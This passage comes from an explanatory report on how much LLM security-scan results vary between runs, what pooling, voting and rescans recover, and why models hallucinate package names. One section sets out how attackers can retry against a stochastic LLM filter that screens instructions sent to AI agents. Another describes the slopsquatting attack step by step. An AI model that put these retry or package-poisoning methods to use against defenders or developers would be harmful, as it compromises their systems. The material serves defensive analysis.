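Consistent results could still be incomplete. On the to-do application, the largest of the ten at about 380 lines, Opus 4.6 at high effort got the same score in all five runs. Each time, it missed every path traversal flaw on the list (a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder).

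### Agreement that consists of misses

Another paper from June 2026, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on four plugins for WordPress, the software behind about 40% of all websites. Each plugin had a publicly documented vulnerability that an attacker could exploit without logging in. The researchers gave each model five different prompts per plugin, making 20 tasks, and ran each task three times, which produced 360 reports across all six models. They counted a task as consistent if the model found the known vulnerability in all three runs or missed it in all three.

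| Model | Found in each run (of 20) | Consistent tasks | Consistent, without the plugin that all models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10, 10, 9 | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 (Codex) | 9, 10, 9 | 85% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11, 14, 13 | 75% | 67% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10, 7, 12 | 75% | 67% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 7, 6, 9 | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7, 7, 7 | 50% | 33% |

The last column leaves out a plugin called Responsive Lightbox, whose vulnerability no model found in any of 90 attempts. The plugin neutralizes dangerous characters in a visitor's comment but then rewrites the comment in a way that makes it dangerous again. Models that examined this code concluded that the first step made the comment safe. Every model failed all five tasks for this plugin in every round, and because these repeated failures counted as consistent results, they earned each model a quarter of the maximum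 consistency score.

Gemini's 95% consistency also consists largely of misses. Its detection total is possible only if it found the vulnerability in all three runs of nine tasks, in two of the three runs of one task, and in no runs of ten tasks. Neef and colleagues also tried Semgrep's free rule-based scanner, which found none of the four vulnerabilities but would have scored 100% for consistency because it is deterministic.

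Qwen 3.5 found the vulnerability in exactly seven of 20 tasks in each of the three rounds, but which seven varied. Half of its tasks had mixed results, so at most three can have succeeded every time. Neef and colleagues compare the weaker models' results to a coin flip. That is a little harsh, since three coin flips all match only 25% of the time and Qwen's three results matched on half its tasks. Still, a user who ran Qwen once would have had little idea what the next run would report.

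The researchers used basic subscriptions whose usage limits spread the experiment over several weeks, so changes made by a provider, rather than the models' randomness, may explain some of the differences between rounds. The study also covers only one known vulnerability per plugin. The 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings, and nobody checked whether the other findings were real or how often they recurred.

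Replit's test from January 2026 gives a similar picture on a smaller scale. It ran the built-in AI security scans of two competing coding platforms ten times each on identical code. Pixee reproduces the results for four flaws:

| Flaw | Competitor A | Competitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Web page that runs a script supplied by an attacker | Varied between runs | Missed |
| Password-like secret stored in a variable | Missed | Found |
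| The same secret in the text of a web page | Missed | Missed |
| Outside library with a known vulnerability | Missed | Missed |

Only one of the eight results varied, and in that case Replit had changed the prompt as well as repeating the scan. Pixee nevertheless presents the changing answers as the main problem with AI scanners. Six of the eight results were misses. More runs would not have helped with the vulnerable library, because neither AI scan had access to a current list of known vulnerabilities.

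Replit's own deterministic scanner found all four flaws. But Replit, which sells a competing product, chose the flaws, the competitors and the prompts. The test is good evidence that such misses happen, but it can't show how common they are.

### Real vulnerabilities that come and go

Galea Curmi and Wilde published the most informative comparison so far in October 2026. It is the most informative because it measures agreement on confirmed vulnerabilities in a large real program. The program passes requests from applications to AI models, and they call it Conduit to protect its users. They scanned about 150 of its files with DeepSec, an open-source harness. DeepSec picks out suspicious files by pattern matching, has an agent investigate them, and then has the same model recheck each finding in a separate session.

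The researchers ran the scan twice for each of 24 combinations of model and agent software. They grouped the reports by root cause, had a model from a different family review them, and required a working proof of concept before adding a new vulnerability to their list. In total, the scans found 265 confirmed vulnerabilities.

The overlap between a model's two runs ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, with a median of 0.50. In a typical case, half of the real vulnerabilities a model found across the two runs appeared in only one of them. The table shows seven of the 24 combinations.

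| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | In both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105 | 106 | 81 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101 | 89 | 70 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 83 | 57 | 0.52 |
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67 | 86 | 48 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 0.35 |

Kimi K3 found 83 vulnerabilities in each run, but only 57 were the same. Similar totals therefore don't show that runs produced the same findings. This also applies to the ten-run Pillow experiment, where the totals fell within a fairly narrow range.

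Galea Curmi and Wilde also report that an average run recovered between 68% and 91% of what the model found in its two runs together. This sounds much better than an overlap of 0.35 to 0.83, but it is the same result in another form. If the overlap is $J$, an average run contains this share of the combined findings:

$$\frac{1+J}{2}$$

An overlap of 0.50 between two runs means that each run contains, on average, 75% of their combined findings. That average would be 50% even if the runs had no findings in common. The combined findings are only a lower limit on what the model could find, because a third run might add more.

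Some of the variation came from the second check, not the search. In the runs the researchers audited, models rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and later review judged 680 of those correct. Many of these 680 were duplicates of reports the model had kept. With duplicates removed, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed problems, including ordinary bugs, and rejected 455. A model could therefore find the same vulnerability in two scans but list it in only one.

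In three of the 24 combinations, the setup changed between the two runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ran at a different effort level the second time, and one Qwen model moved to a different provider. Opus 4.8 found 35 vulnerabilities in its first run and 64 in its second, which may be partly due to the change in effort level. Leaving out all three combinations would not change the median.

The variation was large enough to reverse the result of an experiment. Galea Curmi and Wilde tested whether models find more vulnerabilities when given a detailed prompt and a map of which functions call which. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 found 88 vulnerabilities in the first run and 72 in the second. With the additions, it found 78 and 82. The additions appeared to lower the count by ten in the first run and raise it by ten in the second, but the average was 80 with or without them. With the same additions,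 GLM-5.1, a smaller model, found seven fewer in the first run and 30 more in the second.

Models also differed from one another. GLM-5.3 found more than any other model, but it found only 160 of the 265 vulnerabilities across its two runs. Of the 265, 38 appeared in only one model's results.

Semgrep saw large differences between runs a year earlier, with the now outdated Claude Sonnet 4. Three runs returned three, six and eleven findings, so the overlap between the first and third was at most 3/11, or 0.27, even if the third repeated every finding from the first. Semgrep repeated the test on two more applications. In one, the first run found a flaw in the code that manages users, while the later runs reported problems in the code for events and notes. In the other, only the first run reported a search function that didn't check permissions.

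In Semgrep's main experiment, none of Claude Code's ten findings in the first application were false positives, but all seven in the application with the search function were. The findings seem to have varied between runs in both applications. Semgrep does not report how many real flaws the repeated runs found, so these figures are only a rough guide to those runs.

Semgrep attributes the differences between scans to how agents handle large amounts of code. A model gets worse at retrieving details as its input grows, and when the text becomes too long, the agent replaces earlier parts with a summary that can leave out function names and file paths. This explanation is plausible, but Semgrep did not test it, which it could have done, for example, by repeating the scans on a smaller part of each application. Semgrep also noticed that after enough repetitions, the prompt mostly produced findings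 that had already appeared in earlier runs.

### A kernel flaw found in 8 of 100 runs

Sean Heelan's May 2025 experiment with the Linux kernel predates all of these studies and used far more runs. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes two vulnerabilities. Heelan had already found one of them by hand and used it to test OpenAI's o3 model, which reported it in eight of 100 runs. With this flaw, under certain conditions during login, the kernel's file-sharing code frees the memory that holds a user's details and then keeps using it. An attacker may be able to put other data there before the code uses it again.

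Heelan gave the model about 3,300 lines of code, which included everything needed to recognize the flaw. He told it to look for this type of error and to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm. The model had no tools and could not choose which files to open, so every run started from the same text. The differences between runs must therefore have come from random sampling and rounding errors, not from the model exploring the code in different ways.

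Of the 100 runs, eight correctly reported the flaw, 66 wrongly concluded that the code had none, and 28 reported flaws that were not real. These figures add up to 102, so one of them must be slightly off or some runs fall into two groups. The detection probability, or the chance that a single run reports a given real flaw, was about 8%, but with only 100 runs, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. Among older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

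Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, covering every command that the file-sharing code can process, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. While reading the other reports, Heelan found a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the code for logging off. One connection could free memory that a second connection was still using. He estimated that there was about one useful report for every 50 useless ones, so he would probably have missed the new flaw if he had read only a few.

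Even the correct reports on the first flaw differed. Heelan's own fix had been to clear the reference to the memory after freeing it, and some of o3's reports proposed the same fix. Others pointed out that this was not enough, because another connection could use the memory in the short time before the program cleared the reference.

### Why some scans agree more than others

Models seem to have been more consistent on Snyk's matched findings than on the Conduit vulnerabilities. A finding that appears in all five runs also appears in any two of them, so two of Snyk's runs must have overlapped by at least 0.85 on matched findings, taking all configurations together. The median overlap for Conduit was 0.50 even though every vulnerability in that comparison was real, so being real is evidently not enough to make a finding recur.

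The amount of code probably explains part of the gap. Snyk's largest application had about 380 lines, while the Conduit scans covered about 150 files. Heelan's experiment is the most direct evidence. It used the same model and the same flaw but almost four times as much code, and the number of successful runs fell from eight to one. If the true rate had not changed, a drop that large would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. How obvious the flaws are seems to matter too. In Snyk's small applications, models found standard injection flaws nearly every time and missing resource limits much less often. Snyk's loose matching rule must also have raised its figure somewhat.

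Newer models were not clearly more repeatable. On Conduit, GLM-5.3 found many more vulnerabilities than GLM-5.1, but both had an overlap of 0.51 between runs. Claude Opus 5 had a lower overlap than the older Opus 4.6, even though the effort level for Opus 4.6 differed between runs. None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models. If two runs of a newer model overlapped by 0.9 or more on a program the size of Conduit, while finding at least as many confirmed vulnerabilities, that would suggest that large variation is a weakness of the 2025 and early 2026 models rather than a lasting feature of scanning with language models.

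The studies also suggest that recurrence is a poor guide to whether a finding is real. In its two runs on Conduit, GLM-5.3 found 78 confirmed vulnerabilities only once, while Snyk's false SQL injection report came back in all 25 runs. But neither study measured how the share of real findings changes with the number of runs that report them. Doing so would require checking every finding independently and using one matching rule for all of them. If almost all findings that appeared once proved false, and almost all recurring ones proved real, security teams could use repetition as a filter.

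## What repeated scans recover, and what variable results do to gates and fix checks

Scanning the same code several times and pooling the findings finds some flaws that a single run misses. How much each extra run adds depends on how likely the model is to report each flaw and on whether the runs tend to miss the same ones.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose a single run reports a given flaw with detection probability $p$, so it misses the flaw with probability $1-p$. If runs are independent, all $n$ of them miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that at least one run reports it is therefore

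$$1-(1-p)^n$$

In 100 runs, o3 reported Heelan's kernel flaw eight times, so a single run has about an 8% chance of finding it. Five runs would find it 34% of the time, and a team would need 36 runs for a 95% chance. If a model reports a flaw half the time, five runs are enough to reach 95%.

| Detection probability | Found in 5 runs | Found in 10 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 299 |
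| 0.08 | 34% | 57% | 36 |
| 0.2 | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |

For flaws that a model rarely reports, the last column is approximately 3 divided by $p$. Heelan's 100 runs are compatible with a detection probability $p$ from about 4% to 15%, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 19 to 74. A team scanning its own code has even less information about $p$, because it can't measure how often a model reports a flaw that nobody has found yet.

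### Why real scans do worse than the formula

The formula assumes one fixed detection probability, but some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model reports each flaw in the easy half of a program's flaws in 90% of runs, and each flaw in the hard half in 10%. The average detection probability is 50%, so the formula predicts that five runs will find 97% of the flaws. They would actually find almost all of the easy half but only 41% of the hard half, or about 70% in total, and the later runs would mostly report easy flaws that had already been found.

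Simecek, Čadek and Buran measured this kind of variation in *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They ran 50 models ten times each on 50 CVEs (entries in the public catalog of known vulnerabilities), for a total of 25,000 trials. They chose CVEs that models found in some runs and missed in others. The results were overdispersed (κ ≈ 6.8), meaning they varied more than independent runs with a fixed probability would.

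That figure is easy to misread because a larger κ means less variation. *Silent Failures* almost certainly uses κ in the same sense as two related papers that share some of its authors. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026) calls κ a concentration parameter, and *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. The statistical model predicts a detection probability $p$ for each pairing of an AI model and a flaw, based on the AI model's strength and the flaw's difficulty. The true probability then varies around $p$, following a beta distribution with parameters $\kappa p$ and $\kappa(1-p)$. With κ at 6.8 and $p$ at 0.5, about two thirds of the true probabilities lie between 0.32 and 0.68.

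Under this model, the chance that all $n$ runs miss a flaw is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\kappa(1-p)+i}{\kappa+i}$$

For five runs at an average of 0.5, this gives

$$\frac{3.4}{6.8}\times\frac{4.4}{7.8}\times\frac{5.4}{8.8}\times\frac{6.4}{9.8}\times\frac{7.4}{10.8}\approx 0.077$$

Five runs therefore miss the flaw 7.7% of the time, compared with 3.1% under the simple formula. The first run has a 50% chance of missing it. If it does, the flaw is more likely to be hard for that model, so the chance that the second run also misses it rises to 56%. If the first four runs all miss it, the fifth has a 69% chance of missing it too. A 95% chance of detection takes seven runs instead of five.

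The correction is much larger for flaws that models rarely report. At an average detection probability of 8%, 36 runs would all miss the flaw 35% of the time instead of 5%, if κ were the same for such flaws. Even 35% is optimistic for a team that knows only its scanner's average performance, because the study's κ covers only the variation left after the researchers accounted for each flaw's difficulty, which the team doesn't know.

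### Running several models instead of one

The best model in *Silent Failures* found 26.7 of the 50 CVEs in an average run. Running it enough times to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more would cost $41. A mix of cheap models reached the same target for less than $1.

Mixing models helps when they miss different flaws. Suppose model A reports flaw X in 90% of runs and flaw Y in 10%, and model B does the reverse. Two runs of model A find X 99% of the time but Y only 19% of the time. One run of each model finds each flaw 91% of the time.

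The fortyfold saving is probably far more than most teams could expect, because the researchers left out flaws that models always miss, and no mix of models would help with those. *HoF-Bench* did not limit its test to flaws that models find only some of the time, and it found a smaller advantage from mixing models. It tested ten inexpensive models on 95 CVEs in eight open-source projects, in 7,600 runs. The best model, GPT-5.6 Luna, found 65 of the CVEs in four runs for $128. Twelve runs divided among three cheaper models found 70 for $66.

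Repeating the scans clearly helped. An average run found 68% of what the same model found in four runs, and the three extra runs added 12 to 20 CVEs per model. But the benchmark specified which files to examine, which makes the task much easier than scanning a whole project. Both papers come from AISLE, a company that develops AI vulnerability scanners, and the prices they report don't include the time people spend reading reports. Even after Simecek and colleagues merged duplicates, the models produced three to four findings for each CVE they found.

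### Ten identical scans of Pillow

*The History Is the Detector*, from IBM Research, gives the most detailed data on what repeated scans add. Each of its ten runs on Pillow produced between 125 and 147 findings, with an average of 134. Together, the runs produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, a second run added 32 new findings and a third added 18.

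An average run thus contained 55% of all 243 findings. The table compares the measured results with what the simple formula predicts if every finding has the same 55% chance of appearing in each run.

| Runs | Predicted share of the 243 | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% |
| 3 | 91% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 98% | 85.7% |

Ecologists can estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once or twice. IBM applied this method to the ten runs and estimated that the scanner could report about 302 places in Pillow, of which the ten runs had found only about 80%. Some of these reports may be false, since IBM did not test whether the findings from these runs were real.

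Almost all the variation came from changed verdicts. In 1,061 of the 1,087 cases where a run lacked one of the 243 findings, the model had looked at the code and called the finding a false positive. In the other 26, it had not reached a verdict. The harness gave the model its 8,115 candidates in 1,345 small batches, each from one file and one detection rule. The candidates that the model flagged in some runs and rejected in others came from only 153 of these batches, and verdicts within a batch tended to change together. A single rerun can therefore gain or lose several findings at once, though this doesn't affect how much an average rerun adds.

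IBM also noticed that a single run can indicate which findings are stable. Several candidates can point to the same place in the code. When the model flagged more than one of them in the same run, 73% of the resulting findings appeared in all ten runs, compared with 16% of findings based on one verdict.

Each run used a small model, GPT-5 mini, and cost about $161, while one run with GPT-5.5 cost about $900. The ten GPT-5 mini runs together produced at least 97% of the findings from GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models, so IBM recommends spending the money on repeated runs. But this comparison counts findings, which may not be real vulnerabilities. Given the same candidates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight findings and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 36. Without independent checks, it is impossible to tell whether those two models missed real flaws or avoided false alarms.

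### Keeping every finding or taking a vote

A team with several reports can keep every finding that appears in any of them (the union) or only those that appear in a majority. The table shows how often each rule keeps a finding after five independent runs.

| Chance of appearing in one run | Kept in the union | Kept by majority (3 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 34% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
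| 90% | over 99.9% | 99% |

The calculation is the same for real flaws and false alarms. If a program has 100 harmless places that a model wrongly flags in 8% of runs, the union collects about 34 false alarms and the majority rule usually none. But the majority rule would also almost certainly discard Heelan's kernel flaw, which appeared just as rarely. Voting improves a report only if real flaws recur more often than false alarms. Claude's false SQL injection report came back every time, so voting would keep it.

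*Mjolnir* (2026) shows that a majority vote across repeated scans can discard most of the issues they find. Mjolnir is a system of AI agents that looks for flaws in the code that checks a chip's software when it starts up. Five runs on one such program, Caliptra's runtime firmware, reported 25 distinct issues. Sixteen appeared in only one run and four in three or more, so a majority vote would have discarded 21 of the 25. Most of those were probably real, because all 24 findings from the first three runs counted as real after expert review. However, when more than one expert labeled the same finding, they agreed only about half the time, and the researchers settled six of the 24 themselves.

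Mjolnir can keep findings that appear in only one run because it checks them before reporting them. A second agent tries to refute each finding, and a third tries to write a test that triggers the flaw. A scanner without such checks would add many more false alarms to the combined findings with each run.

*MultiVer* (2026) compares ways of combining verdicts from several agents on vulnerable code samples and their repaired versions. One was designed to miss as few vulnerabilities as possible, and another used a weighted vote.

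| Setup | Vulnerable samples flagged | Repaired samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| High recall | 82.7% | about 85% |
| Weighted vote | 37.7% | 35.3% |

The vote removed more than half of the false alarms, but also more than half of the correct detections. In both setups, the system flagged repaired code about as often as vulnerable code, so its verdict gave a user almost no information. Changing the voting rule made the system more or less cautious but could not compensate for the agents' inability to distinguish repaired code from vulnerable code.

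The best agreement threshold also depends on the task. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) varied the share of models that had to agree from 30% to 80%. Higher thresholds generally helped in confirming that code had been repaired, but slightly reduced accuracy in detecting flaws. When searching for flaws, it therefore makes more sense to keep every finding, use recurrence to decide which to read first, and use another kind of check to decide which are real.

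### Misses that no rerun recovers

Repeating a scan helps only with flaws that the scanner has some chance of reporting. The version of Pillow that IBM scanned contained 21 vulnerabilities that later became public. The rules that select candidates missed 14 of them and a deterministic filter removed two more, so only five reached the model, and no number of reruns could have found the rest. The ten runs together found four of those five, while a typical run found one.

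Models miss some flaws even in code they have been given, such as the path traversal flaws that one Claude configuration missed in all five of Snyk's runs. In *HoF-Bench*, all ten models missed 11 of the 95 CVEs in all four runs, even though they were briefed on the code and told which files to examine. Nine of the 11 were in programs written in C. IBM compared five scanner setups on wolfSSL, an encryption library, and all five missed the same 21 of its 64 known vulnerabilities. Four of the 21 were in assembly code and a header file that none of the scanners could read.

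Agreement between runs can hide such misses. If two runs report $a$ and $b$ flaws and have $m$ in common, a standard estimate of the total is $ab/m$. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, Kimi K3 found 83 confirmed vulnerabilities in each run, 57 of them in both, which gives an estimate of 83 × 83 / 57, or about 121. The two runs found 109 between them, so the estimate implies only about 12 more, but other models had found another 156. The estimate covers only the flaws Kimi K3 is likely to find, and it is too low even for those if some are harder to find than others.

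### A gate that a developer can retry

A build gate is an automatic check that blocks a code change if a scan reports a serious problem. According to Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, many security teams are exploring how to build AI agents into the pipelines where such gates run. If a language model does the scanning, a blocked change may pass when the same code is scanned again, whereas a deterministic scanner would block it every time.

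Suppose a gate catches a certain flaw 70% of the time. The chance that it catches the flaw in all three of three scans is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. If a developer may try three times and needs only one clean scan, the flaw gets through 66% of the time. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because a developer who believes the finding is a false alarm has good reason to try again, and a commit that corrects a typo may trigger a new scan anyway.

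The same scans make the gate stronger if a finding keeps blocking the change until someone resolves it. The table gives the chance that the flaw gets through under each rule.

| Scans | One clean scan is enough | Any finding blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.2% |

The stricter rule also produces more false alarms. If a scan wrongly flags a harmless change 10% of the time, three scans will block it 27% of the time, and someone has to examine and dismiss each of those findings. A team could also save the result for each version of the code and reuse it when someone requests another scan. That prevents retries on identical code, but a one-character edit creates a new version that needs a new scan.

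These figures assume independent scans. If detection probabilities vary as much as κ = 6.8 implies, three attempts get the flaw through the gate about 60% of the time instead of 66%. The same variation makes repeated searches less productive.

A gate with a severity threshold can also change its decision on the same finding, because a model that rates severity afresh each time may rate a flaw "high" in one run and "medium" in the next. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI tools for penetration testing, mentions two customers who got different numbers of findings from repeat scans of unchanged code. It recommends assigning severity from a fixed table and merging duplicates by a code computed from their content. Two runs can then produce similar reports even if the agents took different routes, but neither step recovers a flaw that a run did not report.

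*LLM Security Automation Isn’t a Drop-In Scanner Yet*, by Liran Tal, lead author of Snyk's benchmark, argues that scans by a language model are useful as assistance but weak as a gate. It warns of teams that rerun a scan "until it looks right". It recommends leaving blocking to deterministic tools and requiring proof before a model's finding can block a change. Snyk sells a deterministic scanner, but the calculation above supports Tal's point. Mjolnir divides the work in a similar way. It can post its findings as comments on a proposed change, and the project's maintainers look at them during code review. Three projects have used it this way on more than 800 changes over four months.

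### Clean rescans after a fix

Teams often scan code again after a developer fixes a flaw, and close the ticket if the finding is gone. If the scanner misses flaws at random, a clean result is only partial evidence that the fix worked.

If 20% of 1,000 fixes do not work, 200 programs are still vulnerable and 800 are repaired. A scanner that detects a remaining flaw 70% of the time flags 140 of the 200 and misses 60. Assuming it never flags a repaired program, 860 programs get a clean result, and 60 of those, or 7%, are still vulnerable. After three scans, only about five of the 200 vulnerable programs have come back clean every time, so about 0.7% of the programs with three clean results are still vulnerable.

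| Clean scans | Chance that the flaw is still there |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.7% |

The 0.7% figure for three clean scans assumes that the scans are independent. With κ at 6.8, it rises to 1.3%, which is still low. A low detection probability matters much more. If the scanner reports a flaw in only 8% of runs, one clean scan lowers the chance that the flaw remains from 20% to 19%, and three lower it to 16%. The team may well be dealing with such a flaw if only one of several earlier runs reported it.

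A failed fix can also make the flaw harder to detect. A developer who moves the dangerous code into a new function, as in Zhu and colleagues' refactoring tests, might hide the flaw from the model without removing it. If a failed fix lowers the detection probability from 70% to 40%, the chance that the flaw is still there after one clean scan is 13% instead of 7%. More scans reduce that chance, but the team can't know how many it needs, because it has measured the detection probability only on the old code, if at all.

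Models also often flag repaired code as still vulnerable. In its high-recall setup, *MultiVer* flagged 86 of 102 repaired samples, so a team using it would keep reopening tickets for flaws that no longer exist. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* likewise found that models have more trouble confirming a repair than flagging code as vulnerable.

Rerunning a working proof of concept, if there is one, is a better test of a fix than asking the model again. IBM's system requires the proof of concept to fail on the patched program and succeed again once the patch is removed, which rules out the possibility that the patch simply broke the program.

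### A filter that faces many attempts

Some teams use a model to screen incoming material, such as emails, software packages or instructions to an AI agent, and to block anything hostile. A filter that misses only 1% of attacks sounds reliable, but an attacker can try many times. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

After 500 attempts, the chance that at least one attack gets through is over 99%. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the filter could miss only about one attack in 2,000. The calculation has the same form as for repeated scans, except that the defender now needs every run to succeed.

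If a deterministic filter blocks a message, it will block that message every time, so sending it 100 times achieves nothing. An attacker has to find a variation that the filter's rules miss, and can then use it as often as they like. A filter whose verdicts vary at random may let through a message it blocked a moment ago. Saving its verdict on each message would prevent that, but an attacker could still retry with small changes to the wording.

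A second filter helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. Two independent filters that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss one in 10,000, and the chance of at least one attack getting through in 100 attempts would fall to about 1%. Two copies of the same model are unlikely to be that independent, since they would probably miss many of the same attacks.

### What to record when a scan can't be repeated exactly

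A second scan by a language model will probably produce a different report, so a team has to keep more than the code and the tool version. Tal suggests versioning and reviewing prompts and tool settings like code, and attaching them to each scan along with the exact model version. Without these records, a team can't tell whether a difference between its January and March reports came from its code or its scanner.

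The record should also include the number of runs, because pooling more runs produces more findings. On Pillow, five pooled runs produced about 208 findings on average, compared with 134 for a single run. A team that pooled five runs in January and ran only one scan in March would see its findings fall by about a third, even if the code had not changed.

To measure how much reports vary, Tal proposes scanning three fixed versions of a program five times each and calculating the overlap between runs, matching findings by weakness type, file and line. A team can use the overlap to judge how seriously to take a finding's disappearance. If two runs usually share half their findings, one missing finding is weak evidence that the flaw is gone.

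A record should also include what the scanner rejected or did not finish. Two of IBM's ten Pillow runs left 28 candidates in total without a verdict, and a list of findings alone would not distinguish these from code that the model had judged safe. Simecek and colleagues stored every verdict from the review stage of their scanner, in which a model rejects weak findings, so they could later work out, without repeating any scans, what a shorter review would have kept. For about $4, they had a judge model check 645 findings that only the full review had rejected, and 70 of them matched real CVEs.

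*Mjolnir* describes one of the few published examples of such records in regular use. Each run stores its findings, logs and tool use, and later runs read the list of open findings to avoid reporting the same problem again. For each finding that it tries to prove, the system saves the test it wrote, the output of every command and a short script that adds the test to the program and reruns it. After a fix, a developer can use the script to check for that flaw without running a new scan and relying on the model to find it again. Some flaws can't be tested this way, for instance because they depend on physical hardware. Mjolnir leaves those findings open and marks them as unverified, and their absence from a later scan is not a reason to close them.

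## Why models invent facts, and the example of nonexistent software packages

Language models sometimes name things that do not exist, and running them again often does not reveal the error. For example, a model asked for Python or JavaScript code may recommend a software package that nobody has written. An attacker can then publish malware under that name and wait for developers to install it.

### Text that fits the pattern but is false

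Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this training leads to false statements even if the text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting, because it gives each statement a probability, and those above a certain threshold can count as valid. Leaving aside some correction terms,

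$$\text{error rate in writing} \ge 2\times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. It is hopeless for facts like birthdays, because nothing about a person's name reveals the date. After this first stage of training, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong should be at least the share that appeared only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, it should get at least 20% wrong. Like the species estimate that IBM applied to its Pillow scans, this reasoning uses the number of facts seen only once to estimate how many never appeared.

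Package names partly follow patterns and are partly arbitrary, so a model can learn what they look like without learning which ones exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example where Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote code that loads `@opentelemetry/auto`, which does not exist, and then `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`, which does.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

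Later stages of training are supposed to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than the model would get for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

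They propose telling the model that wrong answers cost points. With a confidence threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, so an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% likely to be right scores higher on average by declining.

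Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so an ordinary leaderboard would have ranked the safer version lower. When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard improved the score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment shows which behavior each scoring rule favors, but not whether a model trained under the new rules would invent less.

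Researchers disagree about whether models will always invent things. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, says hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. But few people would want to use a program that avoids inventing things by answering a fixed list of questions and declining all others.

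### How an invention comes to light

Suppose a model recommends a package, says that a well-known company maintains it, and adds that it blocks SQL injection. Looking up the name shows whether the package exists, but the model may still have described a real package wrongly. Someone has to read the package's own page to find out who maintains it, and only a test can show whether it blocks SQL injection.

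Other security content can be wrong in the same ways. A model may cite a CVE number that is missing from the public catalog or that belongs to a different product from the one it names. Invented vulnerability reports are harder to expose because they usually make claims about what real programs do. Researchers have measured invented package names most thoroughly, since software can look up thousands of them.

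### From a suggestion to an attack

Python developers get most outside packages from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers get theirs from npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to either registry, and neither reviews a newcomer's first upload. Installing a Python package can run its code immediately (*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, 2026).

An attacker asks one or more models many programming questions and looks up every package in the answers in the package registry. The attacker then publishes a malicious package under a name that the registry doesn't have. Later, a developer asks a model for similar code, and the answer includes the same name. When the developer runs the install command, the package manager finds the attacker's package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer. The attacker never has to contact the developer or tamper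 with the model. Uploading is free, and Churilov's survey of five models, with about 40,000 questions each, cost about $1,160.

*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the name for this attack, slopsquatting, to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Slopsquatting is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of popular packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) notes that slopsquatters can collect package names from the models instead of guessing what people will type.

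Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, showed in early 2024 that people do install such packages. Models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli that did not exist, so he published a harmless one under that name. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the package had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those were presumably automated, since mirrors and security scanners also download new packages.

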